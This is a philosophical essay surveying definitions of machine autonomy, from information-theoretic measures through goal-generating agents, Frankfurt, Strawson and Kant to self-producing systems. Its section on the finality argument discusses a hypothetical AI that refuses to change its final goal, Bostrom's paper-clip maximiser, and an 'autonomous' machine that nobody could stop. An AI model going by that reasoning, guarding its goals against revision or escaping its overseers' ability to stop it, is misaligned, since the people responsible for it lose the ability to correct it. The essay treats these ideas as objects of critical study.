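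A machine can easily score well on noise alone. If the coin has a second cell that stores its previous toss, its state consists of two fair bits, so its next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Its present state determines one of the next two bits, because the latest toss moves into the second cell. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the plain measure rises from 0 to 2 − 1 = 1. The conditional measure is also 1 and the inflow is 0, so by these measures the coin is exactly as autonomous as the clock.

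### Position or moves?

The same thing happens with the random walker on its ring of eight cells if we describe it by its moves, clockwise or anticlockwise. Each move is independent of the others, so the last move doesn't help predict the next, and the plain measure is 0.

Now suppose we describe it by its position instead. In the long run the walker is equally likely to be in any cell, so its next position has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An observer who knows that it is in cell 3 knows that it will next be in cell 2 or cell 4, with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Therefore

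I(S′;S) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

Since the environment doesn't affect the walker, the conditional measure is also 2 bits and the inflow is 0. The walker's score is twice the clock's, though the walker also has more states. If the state includes both the position and the latest coin toss, the next state has an entropy of 4 bits. Only the new toss remains uncertain, so the score rises to 3 bits.

So the same walker scores 0, 2 or 3 bits, depending on which variables count as the system. The position scores well because the walker can move only one cell at a time, which keeps it close to where it was. This limit on movement has nothing to do with self-governance, so the answer to the random-walker objection does not resolve it.

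Krakauer and colleagues propose choosing the variables by starting with a small system and adding one at a time. They prove that neither measure of autonomy can fall when the system grows, so a rise in autonomy alone would be a poor reason to include a variable. For example, adding an unrelated clock across the street would raise the delivery robot's score by 1 bit. But they also look for a fall in the flow of information into the system, which adding the clock would not cause.

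The combined test gives an odd result for the copier. On its own, the copier has an autonomy of 0 and an inflow of 1. If we add the random source that supplies its bits, the plain measure rises to 1 and the inflow falls to 0, so by this test the source belongs in the system. The extended system is a random bit together with a record of the previous random bit, which is the coin with two cells again. Krakauer and colleagues designed the procedure to find biological individuals, and it may be useful for that, but it does not test whether an individual governs itself.

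### Granger causality

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, proposes a measure of autonomy for continuous data, such as recordings of movement. Seth adapts Granger causality, a method for deciding whether one series of measurements helps to predict another, to test whether a system's own past helps to predict its future.

In the simplest case, the analyst fits two linear regressions to a variable. One predicts its next value from the past of the external variables only, and the other also uses the variable's own past. If V₁ is the variance of the errors without the variable's own past and V₂ is the variance with it, then

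G-autonomy = ln(V₁ / V₂).

It is zero when the variable's own past makes no difference, and rises as that past becomes more useful.

In *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth connect Granger causality with transfer entropy, which is the inflow I(S′;E|S) when one step of history is enough. Similar reasoning connects G-autonomy with the conditional measure I(S′;S|E). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the natural logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The conditional measure is a difference between two such entropies, so it equals ½ ln(V₁ / V₂), which is half of G-autonomy.

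G-autonomy and the conditional measure can differ when the data are not Gaussian. In the mixer, neither present bit is correlated with the next bit, and neither is any weighted sum of the two. Linear regression therefore cannot help predict the next bit, and the mixer's G-autonomy is 0, although its conditional measure is 1. The clock's own past predicts its next bit without error, so V₂ is 0 and its G-autonomy is infinite.

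Seth tested the measure on example series and on a simulation of predators and prey. In the 2010 paper, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, evolutionary adaptation increased the autonomy of agents in a predation model. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later argued for reformulating the measure as part of a version of Granger causality for groups of variables.

The predation result is encouraging, because we might expect well-adapted animals to depend less on what happens around them at each moment. But a system can also score high because it has a lot of inertia, even if it controls nothing. A deep lake would score well, for example, because its temperature tomorrow depends far more on its temperature today than on today's weather.

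### The gliding bird

A system can also score low on a measure of autonomy while doing something that looks thoroughly autonomous. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (Shirt-Ediss, 2016) makes this objection to Seth's measure and to that of Bertschinger and colleagues. A migrating bird may let air currents carry it most of the way and move its wings only at key moments. The wind accounts for nearly all of its motion, but the bird reaches another continent because of those few movements. The bird is therefore hard to identify statistically as the source of its own journey.

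Averaging the conditional measure over time can hide a rare but decisive step. For example, a machine might copy the environment's bit on 999 of every 1,000 steps. On the remaining step, which the environment marks with a signal, it switches to the opposite of its own last bit, as the clock does. Its conditional measure is 1 bit on the marked step and 0 on the others, an average of 0.001 bits per step. That is almost the same as the copier's score of 0, even if the marked step decides where the machine ends up.

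The bird example comes from *Defining Agency*, where Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use it against a different proposal, that an agent is whatever supplies the energy for its actions. They argue against statistical measures by comparing somebody who falls off a cliff with somebody who dives off it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. The two differ physically only for a split second at the edge, and an analyst would probably need a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives to detect the difference. They add that the usual statistical methods assume weak nonlinear effects and data whose statistical properties stay constant over time.

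Interventions help here, as they did with the lamp. If we held the bird's wings still at the right moment and then let it go, it would end up somewhere else. But we would have to know which moment to choose, and averaging over all moments would hide the effect again.

Barandiaran and colleagues give up on measuring who causes most of the motion. They describe the agent and the environment as two coupled systems, each of which affects the other:

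dS/dt = F_Q(S,E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S,E).

Here Q stands for all the conditions under which the two interact, such as whether the diver is standing on rock or falling through air. What distinguishes the agent is that, during certain intervals, it changes some of these conditions, p, itself:

Δp = H_T(S).

The diver uses muscles to change the conditions once, when leaving the rock, and the bird uses its wings to change them now and then. This account handles both examples well because it doesn't require either of them to dominate the interaction. But it also covers the tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease, which come from inside the body and alter how it interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues do not regard tremors as actions, so they also require the agent to regulate the interaction according to its own norms, which they base on how living things maintain themselves.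 Tremors, like the walker's moves, have an internal source but no aim, and being independent of the environment does not give them one.

### When the environment includes everything

Nowostawski and Purvis doubt that autonomy from the environment makes sense for software. They define autonomy by the sources of an agent's inputs, so an agent can be autonomous from its user, or from other agents, if some of its inputs come from elsewhere. But the whole environment includes users, other agents, stored data, organisational rules and every other source of input. They treat a program as a function from those inputs to its outputs, so no part of it could be independent of them. They accept that dividing the environment into parts can be useful, but doubt that there is a generally correct way to do it.

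The clock, which has no inputs while it runs and keeps changing, is a counterexample only if we don't count its construction and its first bit as inputs. If we do count them, they determine the clock's entire future. The same is true of any deterministic machine once we count its program, its starting state and everything its sensors have received. Only a machine with an internal source of randomness would be an exception. Complete independence from the environment therefore again means unpredictability, which makes a random walker the most autonomous machine.

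Burgess (2020) starts from the opposite assumption in *Information and Causality in Promise Theory*. Promise theory describes systems by what each agent offers and accepts. Every agent starts out causally independent and gives up some of that independence only by accepting inputs from others. Burgess also objects that mutual information presupposes a "godlike" observer with immediate access to both the agent and its environment. An engineer can list the inputs a machine accepts without such an observer. But the random walker accepts no inputs, so by this standard it is still as independent as a machine can be.

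Asking about independence from one thing at a time is more useful. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, say that an agent is autonomous from its environment or from other agents with respect to a particular resource and a particular goal, and otherwise depends on them. The delivery robot can plan its route to the third floor without the staff, but it needs the lift to get there. An engineer can check the first claim by reading the planning program and the second by switching off the lift. Such claims don't apply to the random walker, because it has no goals. The robot has goals, but the staff put many of them on its list.

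## Autonomy as choosing one's own preferences

The delivery robot would seem more autonomous if it chose its own goals instead of taking them from the staff. By this definition, an agent is autonomous when it chooses what it wants as well as how to get it. People apply much the same standard to each other. A surgeon who took up medicine only because their parents insisted seems less autonomous than one who wanted to, even if both operate unsupervised.

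### Objects, agents and motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, give an exact version of this idea for machines. They write it in Z, a language that describes software in terms of sets, and they divide things into three tiers:

- An object has a set of attributes, which are its perceivable features, and a set of actions that it can perform.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
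- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which is a desire or preference that can produce goals.

Luck and d'Inverno use the word "agent" very broadly, since their agents need not sense anything. An unused coffee cup, for example, is an object. It becomes an agent when somebody fills it with coffee, because it then serves that person's goal of storing coffee, and it can go back to being an object afterwards.

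Their example of a motivation is greed. Greed does not describe a state of the environment, but it can give somebody a reason to form the goal of robbing a bank, which does describe one.

The random walker is not a counterexample to this framework. Luck and d'Inverno classify a robot with power but no goal as an object, because it can only use its motors at random. If two people used the walker to settle a bet, it would become their agent, but it would still not be autonomous because it would have no motivations.

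Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations partly to explain where goals originate. A cup gets its goal from a person, and a machine may get its goal from another machine, which got it from a third. The chain must start with agents that generate their own goals, and these agents are autonomous. Autonomy in this sense has no degrees, because an agent either has motivations or lacks them.

### From drives to goals

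Luck and d'Inverno use the example of a robot that fits tyres to cars and recharges or pauses when it needs to, but a delivery robot with two drives is enough to show the mechanism.

In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe represent a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed. Suppose the designer fixes the strength of the robot's delivery drive at 0.6, while the strength of its charging drive varies and equals the fraction of the battery used.

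The robot also needs a way to get from drives to goals. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, give each autonomous agent a store of known goals and a function that scores any set of them by its effect on the agent's motivations. They leave the details of the function open. Suppose our robot considers one goal at a time and multiplies the strength of the relevant drive by how far the goal would satisfy it. Delivering a parcel satisfies the delivery drive fully and collecting the post satisfies it by half, while recharging fully satisfies the charging drive. The robot then works in a loop:

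1. It updates the strength of each drive.
2. It scores the goals in its store.
3. It adds the goal with the highest score to its current goals.
4. It plans and acts, which changes the state of its battery, and then returns to step 1.

| Battery charge | Score for delivering a parcel | Score for collecting the post | Score for recharging | Goal the robot generates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Deliver the parcel |
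| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Deliver the parcel |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Recharge |

(With these numbers the robot would leave the charger as soon as its battery passed 40%, so a real design would also need a rule for finishing what it had started.)

Nobody tells the robot to recharge at 30%, so in Luck and d'Inverno's terms it generates that goal itself. But under their specification, an agent can only take up goals that are in its store of goals. Our robot's designer wrote that store, so the robot generates a goal by picking one from the designer's list.

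### Adopting somebody else's goal

An agent can also adopt a goal from someone else, and how it does so depends on its tier. A person can simply start using an unused object. An agent without motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno call a server agent, may already be serving somebody. If a colleague is using the cup as a paperweight, a person who wants coffee can try to share it, negotiate for it, or take it and risk an argument.

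In the specification, an autonomous agent adopts a proposed set of goals only if no other set in its store would satisfy its motivations better. If somebody asks our robot to collect the post when its battery is at 30%, the request scores 0.3 against 0.7 for recharging, so the robot refuses. If the staff could write the request directly into its current goals, the robot would be acting as a server agent.

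Suppose the designer adds a third drive, obedience, with a strength of 10. Any request from the staff then outscores everything else, and the robot volunteers for all of them. It still has motivations, so by the definition it is still autonomous. This is Franklin and Graesser's agent that does whatever George says, and Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe accept the consequence. They hold that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but that designers can guide its behaviour through the motivations they build in, by "internal imposition". It is strange for a definition of self-government to imply that the designer can control the robot completely by editing its table of drives and leave it autonomous, but would make it a mere server by dictating its list of goals.

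### The regress objection

If the robot is to choose its own preferences, it should presumably choose the strength of its delivery drive too. According to the regress objection, it cannot do this all the way down:

1. To choose a preference, and not merely have it, an agent must judge the alternatives by some standard.
2. Either the agent chose that standard or it did not.
3. If it did not, its preference rests on something it did not choose.
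4. If it did, it must have judged the possible standards by a further standard, and step 2 applies to that one.
5. An agent that has made only finitely many choices must therefore have started from a standard it did not choose.

For example, the designer could let the robot raise the 0.6 whenever parcels arrive late. The robot would then set the strength of its own drive, but by a rule about lateness that the designer chose. Adding a second rule for revising the first would leave the same problem, because the designer would have chosen that rule too.

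The series of standards can end at one that the agent was simply given, by a designer, its parents or evolution. It can end at one that the agent picked for no reason. Or it can go on for ever, which is impossible for a machine that has existed for a finite time and makes its choices one after another. (Preferences might also support each other in a circle, but then the same question arises about the circle as a whole.)

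An agent that picks its standard for no reason is in the same position as the random walker. Suppose the walker moves one cell each morning, and the robot sets the strength of its delivery drive to a tenth of the walker's cell number, from 0 in cell 0 to 0.7 in cell 7. Neither the robot nor anyone else then decides how strong that drive is. When the walker is in cell 1, the robot will leave to recharge with its battery at 80% while parcels pile up, and it will have no reason for preferring this. If the walker is not autonomous, using its position to set the robot's preferences cannot make the robot autonomous.

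That leaves a starting point the agent did not choose. Most who reply to the objection accept this and try to explain why the agent can still count as autonomous.

### Stopping at basic motivations

Luck and d'Inverno end the chain of goals at motivations, which they describe as "non-derivative". This explains what a goal is for, but not who chose it. The cup stores coffee because somebody wants to drink it, and they want to drink it because they are thirsty, which serves no further goal of theirs. The robot's 0.6 does not derive from any other goal of the robot's either, but it does derive from the designer's goal of getting parcels delivered.

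A defender of this definition can answer that people do not choose their basic motivations, such as hunger, either. If unchosen motivations disqualify the robot from being autonomous, they disqualify its designer too. This is a good answer, but it supports a weaker claim than the definition seemed to make, which was that an autonomous agent chooses its own preferences.

It is also unclear which machines have motivations. A robot with three fixed rules could behave exactly like the one with two drives if it recharged below 40% battery when a parcel is waiting, below 70% when only post is waiting, and below 100% when nothing is waiting. Luck and d'Inverno allow a goal to be implicit in a machine's design. If motivations can be implicit too, the robot with three rules has the same drives as the other, and a thermostat arguably has a drive to keep the room warm. If motivations must be explicit,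 whether a robot is autonomous depends on how its programmer wrote the code.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that the structure of people's desires is what makes them special. He distinguishes a first-order desire, such as wanting a drug, from a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's desires. He uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that actually moves one to act.

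Three drug addicts illustrate the idea. All three have the same irresistible craving.

- The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to win. When the craving wins, it moves the addict against their will.
- The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires but does not care which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this addict takes the drug freely, although the craving would have won anyway.

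The delivery robot is a wanton. It has two drives and can reason about how to satisfy them, but it has no preference about which one it acts on. Frankfurt says that a wanton can be good at reasoning.

We could give the robot a second-order volition, such as a preference that its delivery drive prevail when it is carrying medicine. The program could implement this by subtracting 0.3 from the strength of the charging drive. This would be useful, but the designer would have supplied the new preference just like the old ones, and it is hard to see why it should count as the robot's own when they do not.

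Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, makes the same criticism about people. Second-order volitions are only desires, so adding them to an inner conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Somebody could be a wanton about their second-order or third-order desires.

Frankfurt foresaw the series of ever higher desires and argued that a person can end it without being arbitrary. He held that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson replies that this is still arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go any higher. He adds that if the commitment is what matters, the explanation doesn't depend on the higher orders, since people can commit directly to a course of action.

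Frankfurt later explained identification as a kind of decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly and eventually decides that no more checking is warranted. Stopping there is not arbitrary, because each check makes a mistake less likely. The comparison helps less with preferences, because a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it, but it is not obvious that there is a right answer about how much a person should care about their work. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, grants that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but argues that they do not give adequate criteria for being a person.

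Watson instead distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. In Watson's view, people act freely when their actions follow from their values, the principles and ends they would defend in a calm and honest moment. They can reject any of these values, but only on the basis of others they keep, so they can never reject all of them at once. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere. It does not show that anyone chose the values where it stops, since a designer could give a robot a table of values as easily as a table of drives.

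Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, argues that people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, whatever the cause: "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". Aristotle, by contrast, thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. Frankfurt had already accepted in 1971 that somebody else might deliberately have turned the willing addict into an addict. Both people could then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people can both be fully responsible for turning on a light if each flicks a different switch and either switch would have been enough.

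By this standard, a robot could be autonomous even if its designer wrote all its preferences, including the preference for having them. It would need to be able to identify with some of its drives and reject others. Watson's criticism leaves open whether a program could do this or could only store another number that we describe as identification.

### How the preference was formed

Many people find it hard to believe that the origins of a person's motives are irrelevant to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the worry that somebody could brainwash a person into endorsing a motive, and the person's desires would then fit together perfectly. Some philosophers therefore add conditions on how the person came to endorse the motive. John Christman and Alfred Mele, for instance, stress the person's own reasoning. If someone's upbringing destroyed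 their ability to question their own attitudes, whoever had indoctrinated them would be governing them.

This seems to distinguish between two robots that both have a delivery drive of 0.6. An engineer set the first robot's drive to that number. The second robot started at 0.3 and raised its drive over several months because it received fewer complaints when it put deliveries first. The second robot's preference seems more its own, since its reason for the preference comes from its own experience. We would probably withdraw that judgment if we learned that a member of staff had been filing false complaints to get their parcels sooner.

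But the second robot counts complaints as bad only because the engineer made it do so. We can object to the false complaints because they deceived the robot about the facts. The engineer did not deceive it, so we need another reason to call the engineer's influence harmless or controlling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very difficult to distinguish reasoning that makes somebody autonomous from reasoning that undermines their autonomy without already relying on the idea of autonomy. Requiring that the robot be able to question its own learning rule would help, but it would need a standard to judge the rule by, and the engineer may have supplied that too.

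### Strawson's argument

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), Galen Strawson uses a regress of the same form as the one above to argue that no stopping point is enough for ultimate responsibility. People who act for reasons do what they do because of the way they are mentally. To be truly responsible for their actions, they must therefore be truly responsible for the way they are, which requires having consciously chosen to be that way. They could make that choice only by using some principles of choice, P1, which they must have chosen using earlier principles, P2, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything.

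Strawson does not think it would help if the world were partly random. A random event might change someone's character, but it would be absurd for an event they are not responsible for to make them responsible for the result. The walker that sets the robot's delivery drive is a mechanical version of such randomness.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. He denies only the kind of responsibility that would make it fair to punish somebody with eternal torment in hell. Hartman disputes even this denial in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, arguing that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the claim that such responsibility requires people to have created themselves.

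If autonomy requires an agent to have chosen all its preferences, including those it used to choose the others, then no person or machine with a finite past is autonomous, and the definition does not distinguish people from inanimate objects. Philosophers meet a related difficulty, the paradox of self-legislation, when they define autonomy as making one's own laws. A weaker definition requires only that the agent can revise any of its preferences in light of the rest, though never all of them at once. People can do this to some extent, but a robot cannot if its designer has fixed the strength of its drive to make deliveries at 0.6.

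### Can an agent change its final goal?

Several writers on advanced AI hold that a rational machine would never make the most important revision of this kind. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, among others, and calls their reasoning the finality argument. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and by which it judges everything else. The argument runs as follows:

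1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is itself an action.
3. An agent that changed its final goal would stop working towards the old one, which would make the old one less likely to come about.
4. The change therefore scores badly by the current goal, and the agent will not make it.

Suppose a robot's only final goal is to deliver parcels. It expects to deliver 10,000 in its working life if it keeps this goal, and 50 if it changes its goal to looking after the office plants. It keeps its goal because 10,000 is more than 50. The health of the plants does not affect this choice, because it is not part of the robot's current goal.

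"Never" is slightly too strong. If a courier firm credibly offered to deliver 20,000 extra parcels on condition that the robot switched to plants, switching would score better, but the robot would still have used its old goal to make that decision.

The robot with two drives changes its immediate goal when it turns from parcels to the charger, but the same scoring function governs both choices, so it does not choose its own preferences either. Totschnig makes a similar point about a model by Mark Witkowski and Kostas Stathis, in which an agent sets its own agenda but uses an ordering of preferences it was given to decide what goes on it. Luck and d'Inverno allow motivations to change in response to the environment, but they do not specify how.

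Totschnig considers two quick objections to the finality argument and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their goals, as when they give up a political cause for their family, or the reverse. Defenders reply that human minds are a muddle of instincts and social influences and never had a single final goal. The second objection is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that turns the whole universe into paper clips because its makers told it to produce them, and such single-mindedness looks mad. Defenders reply that a machine need not share human ideas of what is mad.

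Totschnig's own argument is that an agent understands its goal in terms of what it believes about the world, so its understanding of the goal can change as it learns. The philosopher Steve Petersen asks whether something shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. Exact technical definitions do not remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, depends on the speed of light in a vacuum. A goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released in burning, would be baffling today. Totschnig concludes that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for practical purposes, determining its own goal.

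This is a good reason to doubt that designers can permanently fix a learning machine's behaviour by wording its goal carefully, but a weaker reason to call the machine autonomous. If the building's owners renumber the floors and the robot works out where a parcel for the third floor should now go, it has reinterpreted its instructions but has not chosen a new preference.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by the values it recognised. A general intelligence understands the world broadly, including itself, so it would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if it serves some value. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from an individual's will, but Totschnig expects such a machine to change its original goal on any of these views.

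This argument, which Totschnig calls incontrovertible, has a gap. A machine could understand that people expect goals to have a justification and still not care whether its own goal has one, just as an atheist can understand a religious prohibition without feeling bound by it. If the machine does care, it already has a standard that ranks above its supposed final goal. The finality argument then applies to that standard, and so does the regress objection, since we would still have to explain where the standard came from.

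The finality argument covers only changes that an agent deliberately chooses. It assumes a machine that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge and judges everything by that goal. In a machine that learns, the two may not be separate, and further training could change its final goal without the machine deciding to change it. The machine would not have chosen its new goal, just as the robot did not choose the strength of its delivery drive, which the walker set.

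More recent work does not always require an autonomous agent to be able to choose its goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines autonomy only by who has authority over the agent, so a paper-clip machine that nobody could stop would be autonomous. The same machine would not be autonomous under Totschnig's definition if it could never question whether to make paper clips.

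## Autonomy as making one's own laws

*Autonomy Without Paradox* (Kleingeld and Willaschek, 2019) explains that the Greek word *autonomos* meant "living under one's own laws". An autonomous city made its own laws instead of taking them from a stronger neighbour. By analogy, a machine is autonomous if it acts on laws it has made itself.

*Kant's Legacy*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out a tension in the ancient idea of autonomy, since laws are supposed to hold universally but free cities may choose different ones. Immanuel Kant turned the political idea into a moral one in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). According to Kleingeld's *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, he wrote it while lecturing on legal and political theory. In Kant's version the laws cannot vary, because a law that an autonomous will gives itself must hold for every rational agent.

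### Kant's argument

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, sets out Kant's argument in roughly these steps:

1. A rational agent who is deciding what to do cannot regard anything outside its own will as settling the matter.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws, so the will must have a law.
3. That law cannot come from outside the will, so it must be the will's own.
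4. A law that depended on some further condition would bind only those who met the condition. A law based on God's commands, for example, would bind only those who had to obey God. If we remove every such condition, all that remains is the requirement that a law hold universally.
5. The will's own law is therefore to act only on principles that could be laws for every rational agent. Kant calls this the categorical imperative.

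Making one's own laws differs from choosing preferences. Two delivery robots can have opposite preferences between parcels and post without either being mistaken. But if a robot decides that carrying medicine justifies taking the lift ahead of the staff, it has to accept the same reason from anyone else who is carrying medicine.

The philosopher Sharon Street defends a view between the two. O'Shea's *A Law of One's Own* describes it as the view that people legislate for themselves, limited only by consistency with their other judgments. Anyone could adopt either "always maximise profit" or "never profit from unsafe working conditions", but could not consistently adopt both. Laws of this kind are hard to tell apart from firmly held preferences.

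Kant's definition excludes the random walker, which does not act on any principle. It also excludes the clock, which scored well on the information measures of self-determination. Khurana reports in *Life and Autonomy* that Kant discusses a clock that moves its own hands. Kant argues that it makes no difference whether a mechanical cause lies inside a thing or outside it.

### Must an autonomous machine be ethical?

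Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply Kant's idea to machines. They complain that Franklin and Graesser, Luck and d'Inverno and most other writers on AI confuse autonomy with independence. A child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5, and calls this an autonomous choice, has misunderstood what autonomy is. Their own argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
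2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The first step requires that behaviour can be explained by reasons as well as physical causes. A hiccup has only causes, but someone who holds their breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Hooker (2018) imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When asked why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water. If it can regularly give such answers, its owner can reasonably treat it as an agent, even if the owner can predict everything it does from its program.

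The third step rests on what Hooker and Kim call the generalization principle. An agent must be able to rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and lying would achieve nothing. The office workers who told the Nazi police they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding pass the test, because they lied to avoid giving the family away, and the lie would serve that purpose even if the police did not believe it.

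The test works only if we apply it to the agent's real reason. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren on routine trips to save time. If every ambulance did this, drivers would ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. A designer could disguise the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and hour, since each rule would apply too rarely to change how drivers behave. Hooker and Kim reply that we must test the general plan behind all these rules. Likewise, they do not accept a neural network's output as a reason. The output causes the machine's behaviour, but an autonomous machine would also have to produce reasons that it could test.

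The third step is the weakest. Suppose an employee pretends to be ill because they want a day off and their manager usually believes such messages. The lie would not work if everybody lied in this way, and it is unfair because the employee is counting on most people not to. But the employee's reasons still explain the lie completely, and we could use them to predict the next one.

Hooker and Kim concede that an agent's reasons need not be good or convincing. They accept that an irrational fear of a bridge can explain why a driver takes another route. They hold the lying employee to a stricter standard because, in their view, anyone who takes a reason to justify an action must take it to justify the same action for everybody. But the employee may not think the lie is justified.

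Some Kant scholarship also counts against this step. In a reply to Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld argues that the immoral agent's own will contains no contradiction, and that one appears only when somebody reflects on what would follow if the agent's principle were a universal law. Elsewhere Kleingeld writes of morally evil action that is based on reasons. Such action is impossible if Hooker and Kim are right.

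Even if the argument were sound, it would offer little protection. Hooker and Kim worry about a caregiver robot that cooks its owner's cat for dinner. By their definition such a robot is not truly autonomous, but it could still cook the cat. They recognise that a machine can be independent of people without being autonomous in their sense, and they want designers to ensure that any independent machine is also truly autonomous. A verifier would then have to show that a machine behaves ethically before calling it autonomous, so the definition combines two tasks that are easier to handle separately.

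### Systems that produce themselves

Some biologists and roboticists understand "making one's own laws" more literally. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, argues that robotics has lost a useful concept by using "autonomous" loosely. In biology, ethics and law, the word means making one's own laws, and it is closely tied to having one's own identity. A thermostat regulates itself but does not make its own laws, so it is not autonomous in this sense, and Smithers thought no robot built by then was either.

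The biologist Francisco Varela proposed an account of such an identity in 1979, which Wheeler summarises in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. In this account, an autonomous system is a network of processes that produces and maintains its own boundary and determines how outside events can affect it without destroying it.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give a more general definition, in which the processes "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". It has two main requirements:

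- Operational closure means that every process in the system depends on at least one other process in the system. The processes may also depend on things outside it, such as food.
- Precariousness means that the processes would tend to run down if the rest of the network stopped supporting them.

A living cell meets both conditions. Its membrane keeps its enzymes and their raw materials together, and the enzymes drive the reactions that extract energy from food and build new membrane. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and the reactions stop. The membrane also breaks down eventually if the reactions stop.

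The cell makes its own laws in the sense that its organisation determines what matters to it. Sugar is food for the cell only because the cell's reactions use it. In Khurana's example, spring prompts a migrating bird to fly north only because of the kind of animal it is. A lump of matter with the same size and ingredients would stay where it was. The organisation that gives sugar or spring this effect also keeps producing itself, so nobody else has to supply the rule.

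Kant pointed out that a watch is different. Its wheels fit together, but they do not make one another, and the plan for the whole was in the watchmaker's mind. Khurana adds that when a computer shuts down because its battery is low, it in a sense follows its own inner nature, but a designer gave it that nature.

For the same reason, Di Paolo and Iizuka say that a robot with a fixed design is not autonomous, however adaptive or lifelike it is. It can change its behaviour only in ways that the design allows. The delivery robot that learned to put deliveries first, for example, could not change the rule by which it learned. A cell's behaviour is also limited, but the cell's own activity produces some of those limits.

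The delivery robot has one loop that looks a little like a cell's. It needs a charged battery to drive to the charger, and it needs to drive to the charger to keep its battery charged. Each process depends on the other and would stop without it, so on a literal reading the pair meets both requirements. Unlike a cell's loop, however, this one does not produce the robot. When the battery runs out, the motors and the program are still there, and somebody can carry the robot to the charger, whereas nobody can restart a cell that has fallen apart. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that their definition may need refining to better account for physical self-construction.

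They do not think artificial autonomy is impossible, since a designer could create the conditions for an autonomous system to form itself instead of specifying the finished system. They also suggest that a machine might sustain an identity at the level of its behaviour without building its own body. They tried out two models of such behaviour. In the first, an agent could give itself instructions but was fragile, which they took as a warning against treating autonomy as a function that designers can add to a machine. In the second, an agent's experience could trigger changes in its neural connections, so that its preferences and lower-level activity shaped each other. They regard the second model as better but do not consider either agent autonomous.

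### The paradox of self-legislation

Kant's version faces a problem that the philosopher Terry Pinkard calls a paradox. It applies the regress objection to laws. Suppose the delivery robot's first law is never to block a fire exit:

- If it adopted the law for a reason, such as that people may need to escape, it already accepted that people's safety matters. In Pinkard's words, "that reason would not be self-imposed".
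- If it adopted the law for no reason, it might just as well have adopted the opposite law. Its choice was as arbitrary as the toss of a coin.

O'Shea describes the dilemma as a choice between redundancy and arbitrariness. If the robot already has a reason to adopt a law, its act of legislation adds nothing, and if it has no such reason, nothing guides that act.

Another difficulty is that a law that binds the robot only because the robot enacted it would stop binding as soon as the robot repealed it. To save time, the robot could repeal its law against blocking fire exits, park in front of one, and then enact the law again.

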